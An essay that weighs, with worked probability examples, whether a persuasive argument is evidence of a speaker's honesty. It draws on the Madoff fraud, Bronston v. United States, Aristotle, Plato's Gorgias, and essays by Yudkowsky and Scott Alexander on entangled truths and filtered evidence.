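# Whether a persuasive argument shows that its speaker is honest

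## What the question asks and what would count as evidence

People often take a convincing argument as a sign that the speaker is honest, especially when they cannot check what they hear, as when a juror listens to a witness or a patient listens to a surgeon who recommends an operation. This habit now matters for AI systems too, because they can give fluent accounts of their own aims. Judging how reliable the habit is requires both probability theory and evidence about how people lie and how audiences respond.

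A stranger asks a woman to let him manage her savings. He explains his strategy clearly, shows her ten years of steady returns, answers all her questions and brings up the risks before she does. Afterward she feels sure that her money would be safe with him. The question is whether she has learned anything about his honesty.

She knows for certain only that the argument persuaded her. Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves its audience toward the conclusion, whether or not the argument is any good. The argument may or may not be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Its conclusion, that her money would be safe, may or may not be true. And the stranger may or may not be honest, meaning that he says what he believes and is not trying to give her a false belief. It is easy to infer his honesty from the argument's persuasiveness without considering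 whether the argument is sound or its conclusion is true.

### Persuasive, sound and true

Bernard Madoff ran a securities firm in New York. In December 2008 he confessed to a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had examined him several times. According to the SEC inspector general's findings, which Kotz (2009) presented to a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, examiners caught Madoff in contradictions, asked him about them, and accepted his answers at face value even when they seemed implausible. One answer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*, was that his returns came from a perfect "gut feel" for when the market would rise or fall. That is a very poor argument, but the examiners accepted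 it. His manner may have helped. One examiner called him "a wonderful storyteller", in a passage of the inspector general's report that Talking Points Memo published.

By contrast, Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, was right about Madoff but failed to persuade the SEC. The Washington Times (2009) reported his testimony that he had worked out in four hours that Madoff was a fraud, but had tried for nearly a decade without getting the agency to investigate his suspicion. The most detailed complaint the SEC received about Madoff listed some 30 warning signs, including impossibly consistent returns and an unrealistic volume of options trading. According to Kotz, the enforcement staff disbelieved it almost at once.

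These cases also show that persuasion does not always depend on reasons. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, distinguishes rational persuasion, in which people change their minds because of the reasons they have heard, from other kinds, such as appeals to emotion or group identity. He doubts that anyone has clearly separated the two, since a film of a factory farm can give its viewers reasons without stating any. Listeners often cannot tell afterward which kind of persuasion changed their minds.

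A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but a bad argument can have one too. Someone who recommends government bonds for astrological reasons is still recommending a fairly safe investment. Few arguments about money are sound in the logician's strict sense. They offer good or bad evidence, and even good evidence doesn't guarantee the conclusion, since a fund with audited accounts and a sensible strategy can still lose everything.

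### Honest, lying, deceiving, indifferent

Honesty is the hardest of the four to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie: a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. This definition depends on what the speaker believes, so an honest person can be wrong. A client who recommended Madoff to a friend in 2005, after years of good account statements from him, gave terrible advice without lying.

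A liar can also be right by accident. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins, so he tells the guards he is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true.

A lie also does not have to succeed. A girl who falsely tells her friend that she has no homework has lied even if the friend does not believe her. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds it "very odd" to make lying depend on how persuasive the speaker is. Some philosophers go further and argue that lying does not require an intention to deceive. They want to count a frightened witness as a liar even if he expects nobody to believe his false testimony. That dispute matters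 little for the woman with the savings, since her trouble is with speakers whom people do believe.

Deception is broader than lying. It means trying to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false, which can be done with true statements. (Many philosophers use "deceive" only for attempts that succeed, but a listener wants to know whether the speaker is trying.) The film producer Samuel Bronston gave a well-known example at a bankruptcy hearing in 1966. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that his company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but it left out the personal account in Geneva that he had used for nearly five years, with deposits and checks of more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed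 the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), where Chief Justice Burger acknowledged that the answers may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade" but held that the perjury statute does not cover an answer that is literally true.

According to a footnote in that opinion, the law of fraud is stricter about false impressions built from true statements, because a person who commits fraud usually selects and arranges what the victim hears. This is closer to the stranger's sales pitch, since he chose which ten years of returns to show, while a witness answers someone else's questions and the lawyer is expected to press him. McKenna similarly argues that a speaker's style can make him appear to be laying out the facts without spin when he is presenting a small part of them, picked to lead the audience to one conclusion.

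A speaker can also be neither honest nor a liar. *On Bullshit*, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), describes someone who does not care whether what he says is true. A liar has to think he knows the truth in order to lead people away from it. The bullshitter picks or makes up statements to suit his purpose, and some of them may be true, but he hides his indifference to whether they are. A salesman fits the description if he has learned the lines that close a sale but has never asked himself whether the fund is safe. He may tell no lies, but he is not honest either, because he is not saying what he believes. On Frankfurt's account, he also has more freedom than a liar, who has to fit a falsehood to the truths around it, because he is willing to fake the context too.

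### Two links

To get from "he convinced me" to "he is honest", the woman has to infer first that his conclusion is probably true because his case is persuasive, and then that he is probably honest because his conclusion is true.

Either step can fail without the other. The step from persuasiveness to truth failed with Madoff, who persuaded people of something false. The step from truth to honesty failed with Ibbieta, and it also fails with a broker who privately thinks a fund is poor but recommends it for the commission, if the fund turns out to be good. A listener can also make the reverse mistake: on discovering that the conclusion was false, he may decide that the speaker lied, when the speaker was only mistaken.

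The second step, from the truth of the claim to the honesty of the speaker, needs almost no further evidence when the speaker is arguing about his own intentions, because people usually know what they intend. If the stranger says "I mean to give your money back" and that is true, he is almost certainly being honest. Whether his persuasiveness shows honesty then depends on whether a persuasive case for such a claim is likely to be true, and intentions are among the hardest things for an outsider to check.

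### The likelihood ratio

Evidence can be strong or weak, and its strength is usually measured by the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the observation is that the speaker convinced his listener, and the hypothesis is that he is honest. A ratio above 1 should raise her belief in his honesty, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. A ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged, however strongly the argument moved her. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What is Evidence?* illustrates that last case with a machine that beeps when someone enters the winning lottery numbers. If it also beeps for all the losing numbers, the beep doesn't help identify the winning ones.

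Suppose 80% of people making a pitch are honest, and that honest speakers convince their listeners 60% of the time and dishonest ones 40% of the time. Honest speakers are then 1.5 times as likely to convince. Out of 1,000 speakers, 480 of the 800 honest ones and 80 of the 200 dishonest ones would convince their listeners. So 480 of the 560 convincing speakers are honest, and a listener who is convinced should raise her estimate of the chance that the speaker is honest from 80% to about 86%.

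Suppose instead that dishonest speakers are more persuasive and convince 75% of the time. The ratio falls to 0.8. The convincing speakers still include 480 honest ones, but 150 are now dishonest, so her belief that the stranger is honest should drop to about 76%. A convincing argument should therefore make her trust the stranger slightly less. The same calculation also shows how much she should trust a speaker who fails to convince her.

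| Honest speakers convince | Dishonest speakers convince | Likelihood ratio | Belief in honesty if he convinces | Belief in honesty if he fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 86% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 76% | 86% |

The ratio determines how far belief should move, but the final belief also depends on the starting one. If only 20% of the strangers who offer to manage people's savings are honest, a ratio of 1.5 raises the probability that one of them is honest to about 27%, which is still too low to justify handing over any money.

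Inferring truth from persuasiveness and then honesty from truth weakens the evidence further. Suppose true conclusions convince 60% of the time and false ones 40%, honest speakers are right 90% of the time and dishonest ones 50%, and only the truth of the conclusion affects who convinces. Honest speakers then convince 58% of the time and dishonest ones 50%. The likelihood ratio for honesty is only 1.16, although the ratio is 1.5 for the first step and 1.8 for the second. Someone who was 80% confident that the speaker was honest would become about 82% confident after being convinced. This is one reason to be careful with experiments that measure whether true claims persuade better than false ones, because they test only the first step.

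Madoff's career shows that a dishonest man can convince experienced people for years, so some dishonest speakers have a chance of persuading that is well above zero. His case alone doesn't establish how large that chance is or how it compares with an honest speaker's. The comparison also requires knowing how often honest fund managers convince the same sort of people, and there is less evidence about that because they aren't the subject of hearings.

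Madoff's case also contains an example of much stronger evidence. Kotz reported that during one examination, an SEC official asked a financial institution that Madoff had named as clearing his trades for its records of the trading over a certain period. The institution replied that his account had shown no activity. That reply would be very unlikely if Madoff had really made the trades through that account, and likely if he had invented them. The official did not follow it up.

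A subtler way to misjudge the ratio is to count the same trust twice. Deliberati's *Informativeness and Persuasiveness*, an essay that models argument in terms of probability, starts from the point that a listener who hears a premise has direct evidence only that the speaker asserted it. The essay then shows that the change in her belief in the conclusion equals how much the assertion changes her belief in the premise, multiplied by how much the premise matters to the conclusion. In its example, Bob tells Alice that the sky is cloudy to convince her that it will rain. To put numbers on it, suppose Alice thinks rain is 50% likely if the sky is cloudy and 10% likely otherwise, and Bob's word raises her belief that it is cloudy from 50% to 90%. Her belief in rain then rises by 0.4 times 0.4, or 16 percentage points, from 30% to 46%.

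But if Alice has no window, Bob's word persuaded her mainly because she already thought him fairly truthful, so she cannot treat his persuasiveness as new evidence that he is truthful. The same applies to the woman with the savings if she has only the stranger's word for the ten years of returns. Only the part of the argument's force that does not rest on trusting him can count in his favour, such as its fit with things she already knew or could look up.

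People who disagree about the main question mostly disagree about how much more likely, if at all, an honest speaker is than a dishonest one to make a persuasive argument. One view is that honest speakers are more likely to, because truths fit the rest of reality and so give them support that a deceiver would have to build. This view takes its picture of connected facts from Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008). A second view is that a skilled deceiver can argue just as well, often by choosing which truths to tell, so a persuasive argument is little or no evidence of honesty. A third view is that there is no single answer, because it depends on what the speaker stands to lose by lying and how much the listener can check.

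## The view that truth gives honest speakers better arguments

The idea that honest speakers have better arguments is at least as old as Aristotle's treatise on public speaking, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle trusted people to recognise the truth when a competent speaker presented it. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that because facts are connected, a liar has to falsify more than he had planned. The two ideas need each other, because the connections between facts supply evidence against a lie, but that evidence helps only if listeners can recognise it.

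### Aristotle on why truth prevails

Athenian citizens argued lawsuits before large lay juries and debated policy in an open assembly. Plato, Aristotle's teacher, distrusted the rhetoric used in both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* (2002), rhetoric in Plato's dialogue *Gorgias* aims at persuasion without knowledge. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, agrees that a speaker can argue either side of a question, but he denies that the facts support both sides equally. He writes that what is true and what is better are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". He thinks that people have a sufficient natural instinct for truth and usually arrive at it. He therefore blames wrong verdicts on speakers who had the truth on their side but argued it badly.

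He also limits this claim. Some audiences will not follow an argument from exact knowledge, so a speaker has to start from things they already accept. The listeners' own stake matters too. Members of the assembly are deciding about their own interests, so a speaker there only has to prove that the facts are as he claims. Jurors are deciding about other people's affairs, so they listen for their own satisfaction and give in to whichever litigant wins them over. The woman with the savings is better placed than a juror in this respect, because the money is hers.

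But Aristotle also writes that a speaker's character may be almost his most effective means of persuasion, and that the speech itself, not his earlier reputation, should make him seem credible. If a speaker can learn to seem credible in this way, a dishonest speaker presumably can too.

Scholars disagree about why Aristotle put arguments at the centre of rhetoric. Christof Rapp reads him as thinking that arguments are the most effective way to make listeners decide as the speaker wants. Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle’s Rhetoric*, holds that Aristotle valued arguments because they give listeners proper grounds for conviction and so help a city to decide well. Part of the dispute is over Aristotle's statement that we are most convinced when we take something to have been demonstrated. Rapp reads it as a claim about what works on an audience. Dow (2024), in *Pistis and Apodeixis*, reads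 it as a claim about which of our beliefs we regard as most secure, partly because the claim Rapp attributes to Aristotle is probably false and Aristotle himself often treats character, emotion and delivery as more effective than argument.

If Dow is right, that sentence doesn't support the idea that good arguments beat other methods of persuasion. Aristotle says that truth is easier to prove on either reading, but on Dow's reading this claim needs other support. Dow finds it in Aristotle's optimism about what people already believe. A speaker has to argue from premises that his audience accepts. If most of those premises are true, good reasoning from them will usually lead to true conclusions, and a speaker who defends a truth will have more material to work with. An unscrupulous speaker can exploit the audience's false beliefs, but his opponent will generally have more and better beliefs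 to appeal to.

This view is plausible for ordinary subjects, such as whether a neighbour's wall has fallen down, but less plausible for specialised ones. Many savers believe that steady returns are a sign of safety. Markopolos saw Madoff's impossibly steady returns as a sign of fraud, but people who shared the savers' belief would have found Madoff's case easier to accept than Markopolos's.

Good reasoning from true premises can also mislead. Aristotle advises a speaker who is praising someone to present chance events as if the person had chosen them. Dow illustrates this with a speaker who calls Helen compassionate because she often visits sick people in hospital, although he knows that she was collecting debts on several of those visits. His listeners reason well, since frequent visits to the sick are good evidence of compassion, but he has still deceived them. Aristotle knew that people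 could misuse rhetoric. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of his answer was that it is easier to convince people of what is good and just. He also didn't require speakers to know the truth about their subject. His claim is therefore about which conclusions are easier to argue for, and it bears on honesty only to the extent that honest speakers more often argue for what is true.

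### How one lie leads to others

Yudkowsky's version starts with evidence, which *What is Evidence?* defines as an event linked by cause and effect to whatever one wants to know about. In his example, light bounces off an untied shoelace and enters a person's eye, the eye sends signals to the brain, and the person ends up believing that the lace is untied. If the lace had been tied, the light would have been different, and so would the belief. He calls this kind of link entanglement, a term that has nothing to do with quantum physics here. Light from the lace also falls on rocks, but they hardly change in response, so they provide little evidence about it. Photographic film does change, so a photograph can serve as evidence.

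Speech can extend the chain. If the person tells a friend over the phone that his lace is untied, the friend learns something about the lace, because the person's words depend on his belief, which depends on the lace. A lie breaks the chain because a liar's words depend on what he wants his friend to think. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that rational beliefs spread among honest people who believe each other to be honest. To test whether the speaker is honest, the friend needs other evidence about the lace, such as a photograph.

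*Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* is about those other traces. Yudkowsky imagines showing a geologist a pebble and claiming it came from a beach at Half Moon Bay, in California. The geologist may answer "You liar" because the rock is the wrong type or not worn enough to have come from a beach, though the claim would sound safe to a layman, to whom pebbles look much alike. Yudkowsky says he isn't a geologist and doesn't know which signs would give him away. This ignorance is central to his argument, because a liar can't cover up a connection he doesn't know about.

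A liar may also have to cover up the connections he does know about. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who has to explain where he was says he was on a business trip. When asked what it was about, he says he can't discuss it because it concerned confidential negotiations with a major client. The other person is delighted that the firm trusts him with such work and offers to call his boss to say thank you, so he has to say that the boss is out of the office. Each answer deals with one question but commits him to something else that she could check. If the trip had really happened, he would not have had to make any of this up, and he could have let her call.

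The same holds for the stranger who wants to manage the woman's savings. If he did earn steady returns for ten years, there are records of the trades, a bank that held the assets, and earlier clients who withdrew money. If he made the returns up, he has to fake this evidence or keep her from checking it. Madoff named an institution that he said cleared his trades, but he did not manage to fake its records or keep people away from them.

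Lies can also become easier to expose over time, because people keep learning new ways to read old evidence. Yudkowsky points out that courts have convicted rapists years after the crime using evidence the rapists did not realise they could leave, and that such evidence has also exposed false accusers.

Yudkowsky does not claim that every lie is discovered. In principle everything affects everything else, and even a penny on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon. But nobody could work out from looking at the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails. People can notice far fewer connections than exist. Some facts may leave no noticeable trace until somebody acts on them. One of the essay's readers gave the example of an AI's hidden goals. Another reader objected that many lies go undetected because people do not care enough to sort them out. Yudkowsky replied that people underrate honesty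 because its benefits involve risks they cannot foresee.

Someone wondering whether to lie can reasonably conclude from Yudkowsky's argument that lying is riskier than liars suppose, and that telling the truth or keeping quiet avoids much of the risk. But a listener needs to know how likely it is that, if the speaker is lying, this particular lie would have been exposed by the time she has to decide. If the stranger's fraud comes out in ten years, Yudkowsky will have been right about the stranger's risk, but the woman will already have lost her money.

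### When the lie reaches the rules of reasoning

A liar who can't fake all the connected facts can attack the reasoning that connects them. Yudkowsky describes this in a companion essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, with creationism as his main example. He argues that to make a plausible case to a biologist that a designer made human beings, someone would have to misdescribe the retina, the brain, the body's proteins and much else. It is easier to misdescribe the theory of evolution, because then the awkward facts no longer seem to support any conclusion. But scientists will defend the theory, so the next step is to misdescribe science itself, such as what scientists mean by "theory". The falsehoods move from particular facts to general laws, and then to the rules for judging evidence.

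He tells a similar story about a man who believes there is a dragon in his garage. When someone asks for evidence, the man replies that beliefs about dragons don't need any. His friend explains that beliefs in general need evidence because a person who draws a map of a city without looking at the streets will almost certainly get it wrong. The man answers that "almost certainly" leaves him a chance of being right. To protect one belief, he has ended up rejecting the standards he could have used to test any belief.

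If a speaker answers a listener's request for evidence by explaining why she shouldn't ask for it, his claim may be one that evidence would damage. The business traveller did this when he called his negotiations confidential, and so did Madoff when he credited his returns to a "gut feel", which left the examiners with nothing to look up. Neither answer proves anything by itself, since real negotiations are often confidential and some good investors can't explain their judgments. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing a rule of reasoning by accusing its inventor of bad intentions, and he thinks most people who repeat bad rules have been deceived by others or by themselves. A speaker's use of a bad rule may therefore be a sign that his claim is false, but not much of a sign that he is lying.

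The same essay includes a correction to its pebble story, in which Yudkowsky imagines picking up a pebble from a driveway and telling a geologist that it came from a beach. One of his readers, a geologist, wrote to say that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so a geologist couldn't tell the difference, although one could recognise a pebble from a mountain. Yudkowsky takes this as further proof that laymen don't know what experts know about rocks. It also shows that a liar can be lucky, since a geologist, the person best qualified to catch this lie, would have missed it.

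### Reason as an asymmetric weapon

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, applied a similar idea to public argument. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), he calls a way of winning symmetric if it works as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. He counts violence as symmetric because bad people can punch as hard as good ones. Documentaries are also symmetric, because a health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. He says the same of emotional rhetoric, because it worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler.

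Logical debate is different, he argues, because the side that is right can offer stronger evidence, cite more experts and appeal to better moral principles. He calls it an asymmetric weapon. He writes of logic that, "when done right, it can only prove things that are true". But doing it right requires starting from true premises, and a listener often cannot check whether the premises are true.

Alexander limits the claim to ideal conditions in which everyone involved is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he grants that this may never happen in real life. He also lists minimum conditions for a potentially productive debate. Two people who disagree talk directly to each other, and both have chosen to be there. They treat each other with respect, and each accepts that they might be wrong. They have no crowd cheering them on, can look up simple facts, and stick to an agreed subject. The stranger's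 pitch fails to meet several of these conditions. He is not prepared to learn that his fund is unsafe, and nobody in the room is arguing that it is.

Even under good conditions, Alexander expects the advantage to be small. When he argued on his blog against voting for Donald Trump, some of Trump's supporters told him he had made a strong case or shifted some of their views, but he did not think he had suddenly converted anyone. He calls truth a weak signal and compares the mind to a delicate instrument in a hurricane. He hopes that a thousand trustworthy people in different parts of the hurricane could average their readings.

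A real but small truth advantage could improve a society's beliefs over many years and still give one listener almost no evidence about one speaker. Suppose 1,001 people each judge a question correctly 52% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if the woman with the savings is one of them, with a 52% chance of being convinced by a true claim and a 48% chance of being convinced by a false one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.08.

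Alexander's argument also covers only part of what makes a speaker persuasive. He expects good causes to win contests of rhetoric about half the time, so persuasion through style or feeling is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). Only persuasion through reasons favours the truth, and a listener may not know whether reasons, style or feeling persuaded her.

Two years later he raised a deeper doubt, in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). *The Secret of Our Success*, a book about how cultures build up useful practices that their members often cannot explain, made him ask whether the asymmetry is reversed on some issues, so that rational debate favours the wrong answer. In a hypothetical village, people soak a certain root for three days before they eat it. A clever young man argues that the soaking wastes time, because nobody has ever fallen ill from the root. An old woman can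 say only that her grandmother soaked it. The root is poisonous, and the soaking has kept everyone from falling ill. The old woman is honest and right, but the young man has the better argument, and he may be honest too. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Asymmetric Weapons*, Davis Kingsley has also warned that some strategies favour the bad side.

Better debating conditions would not solve this problem. The more weight the villagers give to reasons that can be put into words, the worse the old woman does. Such cases are probably most common where people learned what works by long trial and error, and rarer where the disputed facts leave records, as with investment returns.

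### The argument step by step

Put together, the view has six premises.

1. Facts have causes and effects, so a true claim usually comes with other facts that support it.
2. A false claim conflicts with some of the facts around it, so a speaker who defends it has to hide those facts or invent others.
3. No speaker can foresee all of these facts, so the case for a false claim tends to contain gaps and errors that the case for a true claim does not.
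4. The listener knows enough, or can check enough, to notice some of the gaps.
5. When she notices a gap, she finds the case less convincing.
6. Honest speakers argue for true claims more often than dishonest speakers do.

If all six hold, and dishonest speakers have no other advantage large enough to make up for the gaps, honest speakers will convince their listeners more often. The likelihood ratio is then above 1, so being convinced is some evidence that the speaker is honest.

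Premises 1 and 2 are about the world. They are strong for events such as trades, which leave traces in many places, and weaker for intentions, which may leave few. Premises 3 and 6 are about speakers. Premise 6 is easy to accept, because honest people try to say what is true, even though they make mistakes. Premise 3 is less certain, because a clever liar may choose a claim connected to few other facts, or one whose connections he knows well.

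In Madoff's case, the argument failed at premises 4 and 5, which are about the listener. His fraud left the traces that Yudkowsky would expect, and the SEC came across several of them but did not act on them.

Whether a lie survives can depend heavily on how much of it the listener checks. Suppose a lie needs ten supporting falsehoods, and checking any one of them has an independent 10% chance of exposing the lie. If the listener checks all ten, the lie survives about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If she can check only one, the same lie, told with the same skill, survives 90% of the time.

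The table shows these figures as likelihood ratios. Its assumptions are that an honest speaker passes every check, that every dishonest speaker is telling a lie of this kind, and that the listener starts out 80% confident that the speaker is honest.

| Supporting claims she checks | Chance that the lie survives | Likelihood ratio | Belief in honesty if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 80% |
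| 1 | 90% | 1.1 | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 1.7 | 87% |
| 10 | 35% | 2.9 | 92% |

If the listener checks nothing, a story that has held up is no evidence that the speaker is honest. Ten successful checks justify a good deal more trust, but there is still about a one in twelve chance that the speaker is dishonest.

Honest speakers sometimes fail checks because they forget dates or misread their own records. If an honest speaker has a 3% chance of seeming to fail each check, he passes all ten 74% of the time. The ratio for a clean record then drops from 2.9 to 2.1, and the listener should be 89% confident that the speaker is honest instead of 92%.

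The liar's skill makes a larger difference. If careful preparation cuts the chance of exposure from 10% to 2% per check, the lie survives ten checks about 82% of the time. Even an honest speaker who never fails a check is then only 1.2 times as likely as the liar to pass all ten, so passing them should raise the listener's confidence that the speaker is honest from 80% to just 83%.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, and a liar can make them dependent. Suppose the stranger has forged one set of accounts, and the woman checks ten of his claims against it. If the forgery is consistent, all ten claims will pass together, and in the extreme case she still misses the lie 90% of the time, as she would after a single check. She would learn more by asking the bank that supposedly holds the assets, as long as she finds its phone number herself.

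## The view that a deceiver can argue as well as an honest speaker

On the view that a skilled deceiver can argue as well as an honest speaker, a listener who cannot examine the facts herself is usually like a woman who can check a stranger's claims only against accounts he has forged. Four arguments support the view: skill in persuasion does not depend on knowledge, a deceiver can invent evidence, he can choose which truths to report, and he can imitate an honest person's manner. These arguments need to show only that deceivers argue equally well, because a persuasive argument is then as likely to come from a deceiver as from an honest speaker (a likelihood ratio of 1) and so is not evidence of honesty.

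### Skill without knowledge

The argument from skill dates back at least to Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925). Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them when the doctor could not. He adds that an orator who wanted the post of physician would win it over a doctor if the two competed before an assembly.

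In the next exchange, in the text on Perseus, a digital library of classical texts, Socrates asks whom the orator would convince. Gorgias says he means the crowd, and he agrees that these are people who know nothing about medicine, since people who do know would not find the orator more convincing than the doctor. Socrates concludes that an orator does not need to know the truth about anything and only needs a device that makes ignorant people think he knows more than the experts. Gorgias finds it very convenient to be a match for every profession after learning only one art.

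The story is a boast by a character in a dialogue, so it doesn't show how often orators beat doctors. Gorgias was also arguing for the doctor's advice at the bedside, and that advice was presumably good. His success suggests only that persuading people and knowing the subject are separate abilities. But if they are separate, a deceiver can learn to persuade as easily as anyone else. The woman with the savings is in the patients' position, because she doesn't know enough about investment to tell an expert from someone who sounds like one.

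Gorgias accepts that people can misuse rhetoric. He compares it to boxing. If a trained boxer hits his father, people should blame the boxer and not his trainer. But Gorgias also tells Socrates that he would teach justice to any pupil who did not already understand it, and he accepts that anyone who has learned what is just is just, as anyone who has learned building is a builder. It would follow that trained orators never use rhetoric unjustly and so can be trusted, which contradicts the comparison with boxing. Polus protests that Gorgias agreed only because he was ashamed to deny that he could teach justice. The weak step is from knowing what is just to being just, since many swindlers know that swindling is wrong.

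### Freedom to invent

An honest speaker has to work with the evidence that exists. A deceiver can make any argument the honest speaker could, and can also invent better evidence when the real evidence doesn't suit him. The deceiver's most convincing argument should therefore be at least as convincing as the honest speaker's.

Suppose an honest fund manager made money in eight of the last ten years and lost it in the other two. He has to show a prospective investor the two bad years and explain them, while a dishonest manager can invent ten good ones. If the investor thinks that steady returns mean safety, the invented record will appeal to her more than the real one.

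The argument holds better for what a deceiver says than for the records he would need to support it. He can't make a bank confirm an invented account, and he may not know which inventions an expert would see through. His freedom to invent therefore helps him most where nobody else could confirm or deny what he says, most clearly when he describes his own intentions.

### Choosing among true facts

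A deceiver can also mislead without inventing anything. Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes a hypothetical auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Buyers can see unreliable signs of which box holds it, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B hires him. The arguer first writes his conclusion, that box B contains the diamond, at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Above it he lists the blue stamp and all the other signs that favour box B, and he leaves out the signs that favour box A.

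By the time the hired arguer starts on the reasons, his conclusion is already fixed, and no reason he adds can make it more likely to be right. If the owners don't understand the signs themselves, a buyer can learn from the conclusion which owner paid more, but nothing about the diamond. Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious person who lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. Different signs would have led to a different number, so the number is evidence about the boxes. The arguer's sheet and the curious person's sheet may look much the same to a buyer.

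A buyer who can't see the boxes faces a puzzle, even if the law forbids the arguer to say anything false. Each of his statements is real evidence, so it seems that she has to take it into account. But if there are enough signs to choose from, he could then make her believe anything. Yudkowsky's solution, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), is that she learns both the fact he reported and that a speaker with his way of choosing facts chose to report it. Filtered evidence is evidence that someone has selected because it favours one conclusion. It may all be true, but its strength as evidence depends on how the speaker selected it.

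Yudkowsky illustrates this with a biased coin. It lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and at the start both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says that the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, and the arithmetic supports him:

- If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads.
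- If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.
- If he picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the odds are only about 1.4 to 1 that it favours heads.

Suppose a criminal case has 20 independent clues, and before anyone hears them the accused is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each clue points to guilt 60% of the time if he is guilty and 40% if he is innocent, so each clue favors the side it points to by 1.5 to 1. Eight clues point to guilt and twelve to innocence. An advocate who wants a conviction truthfully reports only the eight.

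A naive listener assumes the eight clues are all the evidence. She multiplies 1.5 by itself eight times and gets odds of about 26 to 1 for guilt, or 96%. Another listener knows that there were 20 clues and that the advocate reports every one that helps him, so she infers that the other twelve pointed to innocence. Eight of those cancel the eight he reported. The remaining four give odds of about 5 to 1 for innocence, or a 16% chance of guilt.

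The advocate did not need luck to build his case, because on average eight of the 20 clues will point to guilt even if the accused is innocent. If the accused is guilty, twelve will. The table shows what happens in these average cases with an honest speaker, who reports every clue, and with an advocate, who reports only the clues that suggest guilt.

| Speaker | The accused is | Clues reported | Naive listener's odds | Informed listener's odds |
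|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | guilty | 12 for guilt, 8 for innocence | 5 to 1 for guilt | 5 to 1 for guilt |
| Honest | innocent | 8 for guilt, 12 for innocence | 5 to 1 for innocence | 5 to 1 for innocence |
| Advocate | guilty | 12 for guilt | 130 to 1 for guilt | 5 to 1 for guilt |
| Advocate | innocent | 8 for guilt | 26 to 1 for guilt | 5 to 1 for innocence |

The advocate with a false case leaves the naive listener much surer of guilt than the honest speaker with a true one does. If she meets both kinds of speaker, she should trust a speaker less when his case is very persuasive. In court, everyone knows what an advocate's job is, so he need not deceive anybody by selecting what he presents, but the stranger has not told the woman that he is selecting.

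The informed listener also needs to know how many clues there were. If there were only ten, the eight that the advocate reported leave two against his case, and the odds are about 11 to 1 for guilt. If there were 16, the odds are even. The woman doesn't know how many facts about the fund the stranger could have shown her. She may suspect that he left some out, but she doesn't know how much to correct for it. Economists' models of disclosure, in which listeners treat silence as bad news, also depend on what the listener knows the speaker could have shown.

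In the comments under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky explained how a listener's belief should change while a clever arguer is talking. It should rise with each point, because each point rules out the possibility that he had fewer, and drop sharply when he stops, because he evidently has no more. In the trial, a listener who knows that there are 20 clues should be about 63% confident of guilt when she has heard the eighth and doesn't know whether a ninth is coming. If the advocate then stops, her confidence should fall to 16%. A reader added that people usually put their best points first, so a weak opening is already a bad sign.

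A similar calculation may explain some cases of what psychologists call the backfire effect, the seemingly irrational tendency to hold a belief more firmly after hearing an argument against it. A note on Gwern.net, *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, treats arguments as data points and supposes that the listener sees only some of them. If she thinks she has been given the best ones, she can infer from a weak argument that the rest are probably weaker still, and reasonably move away from its conclusion.

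A persuasive case is still some evidence for a claim even when the speaker has selected what to present. The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't find a convincing case. In the trial, the advocate has a 98% chance of finding at least eight clues that point to guilt if the accused is guilty, and a 58% chance if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7, while the naive listener thought it was at least 26.

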